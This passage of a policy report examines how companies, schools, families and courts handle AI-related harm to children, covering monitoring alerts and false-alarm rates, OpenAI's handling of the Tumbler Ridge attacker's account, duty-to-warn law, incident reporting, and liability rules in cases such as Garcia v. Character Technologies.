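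For a family-owned phone or tablet, parents should enter the child's true age, link the accounts where a product allows it, and keep the device out of the bedroom at night if they can. Keeping it out of the bedroom takes no technical skill and works on every chatbot at once. Parents of younger children should do more, while 17-year-olds can mostly manage the settings themselves. The companies must first make the set-up short and say plainly what the controls miss. OpenAI has admitted that its guardrails are "not foolproof", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. OpenAI should say so on the screen where parents link the accounts.

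Some parents will do none of this because they are ill, working nights, or not interested. Their children deserve the same protection as any others, so companies and schools should design their own safeguards for a child whose parents have never opened the settings.

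## Passing warnings between companies, schools and families

The person who notices that a child is in danger is often not the person who can help. A monitoring company whose only duty is to detect danger has done its job when it sends an alert at midnight, even if nobody reads it. At Lancaster, the school and the state tip line had the same warning, but the families say the boys went on making images for months.

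Few laws require anyone to pass on this kind of knowledge. Teachers must report suspected abuse, but CIPPIC points out that Canada's Parliament has never decided what an AI company must do when its systems detect possible danger. Companies mostly decide for themselves whom to alert and how fast.

### The parts of a handover

A warning passes reliably from one institution to another only if both have agreed on six things beforehand. The table applies them to a monitoring company that detects danger to a pupil at 11 p.m. on a Saturday. The times are examples.

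| Part | What it settles | The Saturday alert |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What obliges the sender to act | A reviewer thinks the pupil may be about to harm herself |
| Recipient | Who gets the warning | The district's on-call counsellor, by phone |
| Deadline | How soon | Within 15 minutes of the review |
| Content | What the recipient needs to know | Her name, what she wrote and when, and what anybody has done so far |
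| Confirmation | How the sender knows that somebody has taken over | The counsellor accepts the case by name |
| Fallback | What happens if nobody answers | After 15 minutes the company calls her parents, then a local crisis team, and the police if her life is in immediate danger |

The step people most easily forget is confirming that a warning was received, because the sender can't tell an unopened email from one that someone has dealt with. A good rule for a contract is that the sender stays responsible for the warning until a named person accepts that responsibility. Any fallback that alerts parents also needs an exception for pupils who are in danger from them.

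American law already requires companies to report one kind of harm, apparent child exploitation, to the CyberTipline, as *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explains. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the nonprofit that runs the tip line, reviews each report and sends it to the right police force. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026. It made a little over 200 police referrals of all kinds in the third quarter.

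The legal duty explains only part of that difference. An abuse image is illegal in itself, and software can match it against images investigators already know. A sentence about wanting to die, or about shooting people, is harder to judge because it may be a plan, a song lyric or a short story.

### How school monitoring software works

The process usually has four steps.

1. **Scan.** The software searches what pupils type, look up and store on school accounts, using lists of words or a trained model.
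2. **Flag.** A match produces an item with the pupil's name and the text.
3. **Human review.** At some companies, employees read the item and discard obvious mistakes. Fewer than half of the vendors that O'Daffer and colleagues examined advertised this step.
4. **Contact.** The company alerts someone at the school, who decides what to do.

Bend Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* describes how a school using GoGuardian Beacon handles warnings. A staff member named Feby gets an email, or a phone call if the risk is very high, and decides whether to see the pupil or ring the family. Outside school hours, the company contacts someone else in the county, which in some districts means the police. Feby's false alarms have included one girl's search for song lyrics and another's search for something to do with anime. About a third of her pupils come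 from homes where English is not the first language, and they often use alarming English words without meaning anything alarming.

Figures on false alarms are scarce because vendors keep them private, but a public records request in Lawrence, Kansas, produced some. An Associated Press analysis carried by MarketBeat found that the monitoring company Gaggle had sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nothing of concern, including over 200 that came from homework. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *GoGuardian* found that most of the websites GoGuardian's software flagged were harmless, including health articles, job advertisements and college recruitment pages. GoGuardian acknowledges "noise" in its user guides and defends it, presumably because failing to notice a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary phone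 call.

### Why most alerts are false

A district can buy fairly accurate software and still get mostly false alerts, because pupils in crisis are rare. If 50 of a district's 50,000 pupils are in crisis, software that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else will produce 40 correct alerts and about 500 false ones.

- True alerts: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- False alerts: 49,950 × 0.01 ≈ 500
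- Share of alerts that are real: 40 ÷ 540 ≈ 7%

The software raises no alert for ten pupils in crisis. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that it classifies 99% of pupils correctly, yet only about one in 14 alerts a counsellor opened would involve a child in crisis.

Even if the software caught all 50 pupils in crisis, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 9%. Cutting the rate of false alerts from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 44%. A human reviewer can have a similar effect. If reviewers discard 90% of the false alerts and mistakenly discard 10% of the true ones, the school gets 36 true alerts and 50 false ones, so 42% are real, but four more pupils in crisis go uncontacted.

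The school in Lawrence found something of concern in over a third of its alerts. This figure and the 7% measure different things, because something of concern need not be a crisis.

Checking alerts can be worthwhile even if only 7% are correct. At half an hour each, 540 alerts take 270 hours of staff time, or less than seven hours for each pupil in crisis whom the school reaches. The harm done by the other 500 depends on the response. A quiet word with a counsellor the next morning does a wrongly flagged pupil little harm, but a midnight visit from two police officers can do a great deal. The first response should therefore be gentler when the evidence behind an alert is weaker.

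### Police visits, discipline and outing

Schools often respond to alerts with discipline or police. EdSurge's *Surveillance Tools Are Supposed To Keep Students Safe* (2022) reports a survey in which 78% of teachers whose schools used monitoring software said the school had used it to flag pupils for discipline, and 54% said it had led to a pupil seeing a counsellor, therapist or social worker. EdSurge also reports that Baltimore's public schools were sending police after hours to pupils who had typed certain words on school computers. According to EFF, a study by the research organisation RAND found that districts decide for themselves how to respond, and that those without mental health staff often pass alerts to police who have no training in mental health crises.

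Alerts are more likely to go to the police at night and during holidays, because the police are the only service that always answers. A district that leaves scanning on over the summer with no counsellor on call is in effect choosing to send alerts to the police. It could share the cost of on-call staff with neighbouring districts, or send out-of-hours alerts to a crisis team. If it can do neither, it should tell parents that nobody will read alerts over the summer.

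An alert can also reveal private information unrelated to danger. The Seattle Times and the Associated Press investigated schools in Vancouver, Washington, that use Gaggle, which monitors about six million pupils in 1,500 districts. Their report, reprinted by Value The Markets as *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, found that the technology had outed LGBTQ+ children and damaged pupils' trust in staff. A call home about a flagged message can tell parents something their child had told only a friend. Gaggle used to flag words such as "gay" and "lesbian" but has stopped, according to an article on its website.

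The companies can point to successes. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) described intercepting explicit videos that a man in Michigan had tried to send to an 11-year-old girl in New York. The alert about the flagged document in the North Carolina lawsuit reached the parents in time for them to act. These examples don't show how many children the software helps overall, because companies choose which stories to tell and nobody counts the pupils who learned to keep their worries off the school account.

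A district that keeps the software can limit the damage by using it only in cases of abuse or danger to life, never for discipline. When staff call home, they should not mention a pupil's private life unless it bears on the danger. The district should also record the outcome of every alert, because otherwise it cannot know its false-alarm rate.

### What chatbot companies tell parents and police

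Chatbot companies run a similar process on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations for trained reviewers, who read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to investigators, who assess the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

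OpenAI may alert parents with linked accounts, without sharing a transcript, when its system and a reviewer detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026 it has also told them when it closes a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2025 that if a minor had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. This is the right kind of fallback, but the company can use it only if it knows who and where the child is. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested the parental alerts, some never came and one took three days.

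Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Emergency services could not visit them all, and most are probably better served by a helpline number and a message encouraging them to talk to someone they trust. A company therefore has to reserve its alerts for a small fraction of these conversations, and it will sometimes choose wrongly.

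For school accounts, the company's customer is the district, so the company could send a warning to a named counsellor there without knowing who the parents are, but it doesn't currently do so. The company has no such contact for a teenager's personal account, and a school cannot expect to hear from it about those conversations.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school before dying by suicide. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 other people were wounded.

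OpenAI had known about the attacker's account for eight months. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister that its automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

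O'Leary said the reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

The threshold was poorly suited to the decision. Whether violence is imminent matters for sending an armed officer tonight, but a warning early enough to be useful will often concern violence that is not yet imminent. OpenAI seems to have had only two choices, a ban or a police referral, with no intermediate option such as asking a local mental health or threat-assessment team to check on the user. The ban protected OpenAI's service from misuse but did not protect the people of Tumbler Ridge. It also left the company able to see less of the attacker's activity, since she continued under an account it did not connect to her.

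How OpenAI decided not to tell the Canadian police is in dispute. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September allege that its investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved and denied that public relations played any part. The chat records might help settle what the reviewers saw, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

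Before the shooting, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote afterwards that under the new rules the company would refer the June account. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. In April, Altman apologised for not alerting the police. In October, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence.

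OpenAI's referrals to police have risen sharply. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives an earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year, while Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's figure of more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has not said how many of these led police to a real danger. People who plan an attack are far rarer than pupils in crisis, so false alarms are likely to make up a much larger share of warnings to police. In August, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported a user to San Francisco police over alleged threats to its chief executive. The user told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police neither detained nor charged him, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera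 that current models cannot "reliably" separate a hypothetical conversation from a dangerous one.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had a name and some disturbing text, but they would have needed grounds to do more than ask questions. Still, they would have had eight months to combine this information with anything else they knew.

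### A therapist's duty to warn

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California in September. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), it was the 38th case over the shooting in that court. Their first claim is that OpenAI should have warned the police, and it relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision about a psychotherapist. No court has yet applied that decision's duty to warn to an AI company.

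In 1969 a student at Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody told the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and about two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which can mean warning the victim. Telling the police had not been enough, because they closed the matter and nobody passed the warning on to Tarasoff.

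The differences between a therapist and a chatbot company help each side of the argument. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, meets them and can ask what they mean, while OpenAI's reviewers see text from strangers, selected by software from hundreds of millions of accounts. But the company has an exact record of every word, and it invites people to confide in its product. Whether a threat identifies the victim may matter more in court. In a 1980 California case, a boy in custody threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and killed one after the county released him. The state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn. A user who writes about shooting people in general looks more like that boy than like Tarasoff's killer. The province, however, is asking for a warning to the police, which does not require a victim's name.

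In his *Tarasoff* dissent, Justice William Clark argued that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and that violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing American states before and after they adopted duties to warn. He found that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. This is one study, and other differences between the states could have affected the result, but Clark's reasoning is plausible.

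The harm from requiring warnings is harder to predict for chatbots than for therapists. A patient who leaves therapy loses treatment, while a teenager who stops confiding in ChatGPT might talk to a friend or might move to a chatbot with no safeguards. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera, in the article that Grenada Chronicle republished, that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far" for her, though she finds the danger of mass violence hard to dismiss. A narrower duty, covering only what a company's existing checks have found and a human reviewer has judged to be a serious danger, would avoid part of her objection. Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session. A chatbot could do the same in two sentences, so that a 16-year-old knows that questions about his sexuality will stay private but a plan to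 hurt somebody will not.

Canada's government has proposed a weaker rule in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to take emergency measures in a crisis and publish safety plans. Under section 58, according to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a company must disclose its criteria for passing a dangerous chat to the police, "if any exist". A company could comply by reporting that it has none. The article's objection is that companies will read the clause as encouragement to give police private conversations that would otherwise require a judge's permission. Different companies could respond in either way. The clause would leave less to each company's discretion if it set the threshold itself and required a record of every decision on whether to refer a chat to police. The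 bill was at second reading in the House of Commons in August.

### Incident reports and a shared log

When an institution doesn't share a warning about harm to one child, the next institution has to discover the same danger itself. Jiao and colleagues found all 1,331 of their incidents in voluntary collections built from news, lawsuits and campaigners' reports, because no law in their material requires a company to file a report when its AI harms a child. They propose a compulsory report with a few standard fields: the child's age band, where the system was in use, whether the child used it or only appeared in an image, and what kind of company supplied it.

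A legislature could build on existing work. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to tell the national regulator about any serious incident by a set deadline. The OECD has drawn up a common format for such reports so that countries can compare them. Jiao and colleagues would add the fields about children to both. However, the EU duty covers only high-risk systems, so it would miss most companion chatbots unless legislators widened it.

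OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months from early 2027, with data and anonymised examples. This is useful, but the company can pick flattering numbers because it decides what to count. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at these safety systems are those who make money from them. A regulator should at least be able to ask for the cases that the company decided not to refer, which would have included the June 2025 account.

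Regulators will have to interpret report totals carefully, because reports of child exploitation can rise when a company's detection improves. Punishing companies for high numbers would encourage them to look less hard. American aviation has a system that addresses this problem. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and a similar scheme for AI should not shield a company that has seriously harmed a child.

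Schools would gain most from a log of near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes OpenAI's letter about Tumbler Ridge, but by the time a case becomes public it is usually too late to help the people involved. A technician in one district might notice that pupils can reach a chatbot through the search page although the district has blocked chatbots. If she posts the product, the date and the setting that failed, other districts can check their laptops that week. The consortium that districts already use to share privacy agreements could host the log.

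A log of warnings must not become another collection of children's private information. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools what Gaggle had flagged, the schools accidentally sent them almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, which had been stored without a password, according to Newsday. An entry needs to name the product and describe the failure, not quote the child. In a district of 900 pupils, an exact age and date can identify a child even without a name, so small districts should give an age range and a month instead.

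## Enforcing the duties and compensating the harmed

A company or school that neglects its duties to a child may face no consequences unless someone can make it pay or change its conduct. In the United States, that someone is usually a family with a lawyer, a state attorney general or a federal regulator.

An invented case shows the obstacles a family can face. Nora is 15 and goes to a public school. Two boys in her year use an online image service to make a sexualised deepfake of her. One boy's parents knew he had done the same to another girl and did nothing. A teacher reports the image to the deputy head on Monday, but the school waits until Friday to act, by which time most of the year group has seen it. Nora changes schools and needs years of therapy. The image service has a web address but no company name, and nobody can find its owner.

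### What the family has to prove

In a negligence claim, Nora's lawyers must show that each defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach helped cause her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law compensates.

Product liability depends on a defect instead of a breach of duty, so a family may not need to prove carelessness. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* lists the usual defects as manufacturing mistakes, dangerous designs and missing warnings. Nora could argue that the image service has a defective design because it will make a fake nude from a schoolgirl's photograph. She could not use this law against her school, which neither made nor sold the service.

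Causation is often the hardest part. The basic test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's failure. When there are several causes, this test can clear every defendant, because each can argue that the others' failures were enough to cause the harm, so many courts ask whether a failure was a substantial factor in the harm. Liability also depends on timing. If 30 pupils had seen the picture by Monday and 300 by Friday, the school can be liable only for the spread after Monday. Few juries can divide a girl's distress between the two periods, so they usually assign each defendant a percentage of the fault.

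Suicide makes causation even harder to prove. American courts long treated it as an independent act that broke the causal link to anyone else's earlier wrong, with exceptions for hospitals and prisons that had custody of the person. Many courts now ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. A chatbot company that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts can hardly claim that a user's suicide was unforeseeable, but it can still dispute the cause, as OpenAI does in the Raine case by pointing to signs of risk before Adam used ChatGPT. An earlier illness is only a partial defence, because a defendant that makes a vulnerable child's condition worse is generally liable for the worsening.

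A deliberate act by another person can also break the causal link, unless it is the kind of act the defendant should have guarded against. A storage company that leaves its gate open, for example, cannot use the thief's actions as a defence. Likewise, the boys' conduct is no defence for a service that exists to make such pictures. The answer is less clear when a general chatbot helps somebody commit a crime. In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI relies on free speech as well as lack of foreseeability, and a victim's widow disputes the first defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

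### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the best-known American case over a chatbot and a child. In October 2024, she sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Character.AI user. Jiao and colleagues examined the same death.

Her complaint describes harm both at home and at school. Sewell withdrew from his family, left a basketball team and did worse at school. His parents sent him to a therapist who, not knowing about the chatbot, blamed social media. They later took away his phone, but he found it.

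On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She was ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's account was true.

Conway found that the app could be treated as a product in liability claims about its design, including its lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems and its imitation of human mannerisms, but not in claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

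The defendants also argued that the Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage", which left the question open.

Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of Sewell, the usual ground in Florida for a duty to prevent suicide. Conway still found a duty, because the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing its product and was in a position to control that risk. On warnings, the defendants argued that Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's technology or usually read warnings. Conway did not require her to show this at the outset, but it could have mattered at trial, because under Florida law a person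 who ignored a warning cannot win by arguing that it was inadequate.

Google said it had not made or distributed the app. Conway let the claims against the company continue, based on allegations that Google had built the underlying model and supplied computing services tailored to the start-up's needs. This matters to families because a large developer may be able to pay when a small deployer cannot.

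In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the ruling dangerous for the whole AI industry. He thinks words strung together are plainly speech, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. He also fears that developers will stop letting other companies build on their models. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling on speech. The speech objection is strong where a family complains about a chatbot's romantic replies. It is weaker for a missing age check or reporting button, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot says. Goldman answers that the government cannot compel age checks online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court accepted them for pornography sites.

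No higher court reviewed the decision. FIRE, a free-speech group, explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was "in principle" (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Settling spared the families a trial, but no jury examined the evidence, and other families cannot learn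 what the claims were worth because the parties did not announce the terms.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debts and a $20 million opening bid from Disney (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The reasons it gave included high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Two years earlier, Google had agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and had rehired its founders. An American bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and a child with a new claim has to wait behind secured lenders.

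### Rulings since Garcia

Later rulings have mostly been about procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit against OpenAI by the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself. A state court is hearing a separate case over the mother's death, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal judge doubted the state case would settle everything. The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the man's use of ChatGPT.

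On the same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that his former girlfriend had asked for this because she feared he would use ChatGPT to plan threats. The order was temporary, but it protected someone other than the account holder before any further harm occurred.

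No appeals court is known to have decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech. The coordinated California cases against OpenAI may resolve the first question. The social media verdicts show that a jury can accept a claim about design, but those companies have appealed.

### Who pays when one party is missing

Suppose a jury sets Nora's damages at $1 million and finds the image service 50% at fault, the school 30%, and the two boys and their parents 20%.

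Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The school owes $300,000 and the families $200,000, so Nora receives $500,000. Under joint liability, she can collect the whole $1 million from any defendant, which may then claim the others' shares. Since nobody can collect from the image service, the school and the families cover its half. If they divide it in proportion to their own fault, the school pays $600,000 and the families $400,000. If the families have only $200,000, the school pays $800,000 although it bears only 30% of the fault.

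| Rule | School pays | Families pay | Nora receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint, and everyone present can pay | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint, but the families have only $200,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Either rule, if the families have only $200,000 and the law caps the school's payment at $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

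Supporters of joint liability say that since somebody must bear the missing half of the damages, it should be a careless school rather than an innocent girl. Opponents reply that the rule encourages lawyers to pursue whichever defendant has money, however small its part in the harm. The school would also be paying out of the budget for its other pupils, and $500,000 would pay for perhaps five counsellors for a year.

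Many American states have compromised between joint and proportionate liability. In Pennsylvania, a defendant generally pays for others only if it bears at least 60% of the fault, so neither the school nor the families would cover the missing half. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as therapy bills, and proportionate liability to distress. If $200,000 of Nora's damages were for therapy and $800,000 for distress, she could collect the full $200,000 and half of the $800,000, for a total of $600,000.

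States also differ on whether a jury can assign fault to a company that is not in court. Where it can't, the jury has to divide the whole $1 million between the school and the families, and Nora could recover all of it even under proportionate liability. Families who sue unidentified companies, as those in the Lancaster case have done, would benefit from learning their state's rule early.

### Covering the missing half

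The companies that an anonymous service depends on are easier to find than the service itself. A legislature could require app stores, web hosts and payment firms to cut off a service once they are notified that it makes sexualised deepfakes, and make them liable for part of the damages if they keep serving it. In Britain, Ofcom can already ask a court to make payment and advertising firms withdraw from a site that breaks the Online Safety Act, or to make internet providers block it. Cutting off payments can work quickly. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped payments to Pornhub, and within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified users.

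Payment firms may also cut off lawful customers to be safe. In July 2025 the games site Itch.io hid thousands of adult games after pressure from payment companies. Operators can move to another host or take cryptocurrency, and American hosts may claim immunity under Section 230. The rule would not help the first victim, because liability would begin only after a complaint.

A compensation fund could pay the first victim as well. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, with money from a levy on motor insurers. If image tools harmed 200 children a year and each had a missing share of $500,000, an equivalent fund would need $100 million a year. If minors held 25 million accounts with image or chatbot services, a levy on the companies that run them would come to $4 per account a year.

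Careful companies would object to paying for harm caused by criminals, and a flat levy gives no company a reason to improve. A levy that rose with a company's own record of incidents would be better, though it would give companies a reason to hide incidents. Administrators would also find some claims harder to assess than others. They could easily recognise a sexualised deepfake but would struggle to decide whether a chatbot caused a teenager's depression, so a fund would be a better remedy for Nora than for Emma.

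Compulsory insurance addresses a different danger, that a known company will run out of money. A state could require proof of insurance before a company sells AI to schools, and the insurer would have its own reason to check the product. But a state cannot enforce this requirement against an anonymous operator, and the insurance may be hard to buy. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. High premiums would also favour the largest companies. A company with full cover may take less care unless its premium depends on its conduct.

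Reversing the burden of proof would help most when a company can be found but holds the evidence. Normally the family must prove that the chatbot caused the harm. If the company had to prove otherwise, it would have a strong reason to keep complete records. But most American teenagers use chatbots and many are depressed, so a company that could not disprove a link might have to pay for an illness its chatbot did not cause.

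The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive allows national funds to compensate victims who cannot recover damages from anyone.

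In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or feared it because their mothers took the hormone DES in pregnancy, but they could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them sue makers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay according to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. The rule would fit Nora's case poorly, because image tools differ in their safeguards while the DES pills were alike. Companies that obey court orders would also end up paying for those that hide.

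### Contracts, caps and immunity

An indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses, can change who finally pays after a jury divides the fault. Suppose a jury awards a pupil $1 million over a school chatbot and puts 70% of the fault on its supplier and 30% on the district. If the district had promised to indemnify the supplier for claims by pupils, the supplier could pay its $700,000 and then demand that sum from the district. The pupil would be paid in full, but the supplier would have no financial reason to fix the chatbot.

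A supplier's promise to indemnify a district is worth little if the supplier can't pay, so a start-up like AllHere, which built the Los Angeles chatbot, needs insurance to back such a promise. Districts should refuse to indemnify suppliers for their own faults. Some states already bar public bodies from signing open-ended indemnities, and a legislature could make such clauses unenforceable when a pupil is harmed.

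Damage caps limit what a victim can recover, whatever the jury decides. Massachusetts generally limits negligence claims against a public body to $100,000, so the mother in the Northampton case could win such a claim at trial and still receive no more than that from the city. If the same cap applied in Nora's case and she got only $200,000 from the families, she would receive $300,000 under either liability rule, as the last row of the table shows. A cap on negligence claims may not apply to contract claims, so a district with a bad indemnity clause could owe its supplier more than it could owe the child.

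Immunity can remove the school's share of liability. In North Carolina, where Emma lives, a family can generally sue a school board for negligence only to the extent that the board has bought insurance covering the claim. Legislators have good reason for such rules, since one large award could close a small district's library. But a school that cannot be sued has less reason to prevent harm, and other defendants or the child must bear its share of the loss. A state that keeps immunity could pay victims from a state fund and have an inspector enforce the school's duties.

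European governments have less freedom to hand off responsibility. The Council of Europe's *Business and Human Rights* explains that under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state cannot escape its obligations by delegating education to private bodies. It also recommends that states ensure that children have an effective remedy and that a company's own complaints procedure does not prevent them from going to court.

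### Private suits and public enforcement

A private suit is the main way for an injured child to get money, and it lets the family's lawyers demand the defendant's internal documents. But it requires a victim who is willing to sue, it can take years, and it can end in a confidential settlement. Lawyers who are paid from the damages will usually prefer a case about a death or severe injury to one about a thousand children who each lost some sleep.

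State attorneys general can act on those smaller harms because they usually need not prove that a product made a particular child ill. The eight who sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege that it made false claims of safety, including to parents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. That puts pressure on OpenAI to settle, but it could also leave the company with conflicting orders.

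Attorneys general can also intervene where no family has a claim. Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a large group of them told the court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet, including age assurance that relies on more than a stated birthday, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale. The company had already removed open-ended chat for users it identified as minors, but the states said this was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In the notice, the states only reserve the right to object, and only Kentucky among them had sued the company. According to the notice, talks with Character.AI had failed before the bankruptcy.

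Public enforcement has its own weaknesses. An attorney general has many other cases and, in most states, an election to win. Penalties normally go to the state. Even the fund that a judge ordered Meta to pay for in New Mexico is meant to reduce harm, not to compensate individual children.

Specialist regulators can act before a child is hurt, if they have the power and staff. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Google's parent, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The FTC can seek penalties for a breach of COPPA, but usually not for a company's first unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act. European regulators can often fine a company for a first breach. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because it had no effective age checks. Under the EU's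 AI Act, fines for banned practices can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but none of that money goes to the person harmed.

Legislators can link regulatory enforcement to victims' lawsuits. In EU competition law, a national regulator's final decision that a company broke the rules counts as proof of the breach when a victim sues in that country. The victim then has to prove only causation and loss. A similar rule for AI would save a family the cost of proving how a chatbot works, though companies would probably fight regulators' findings much harder.
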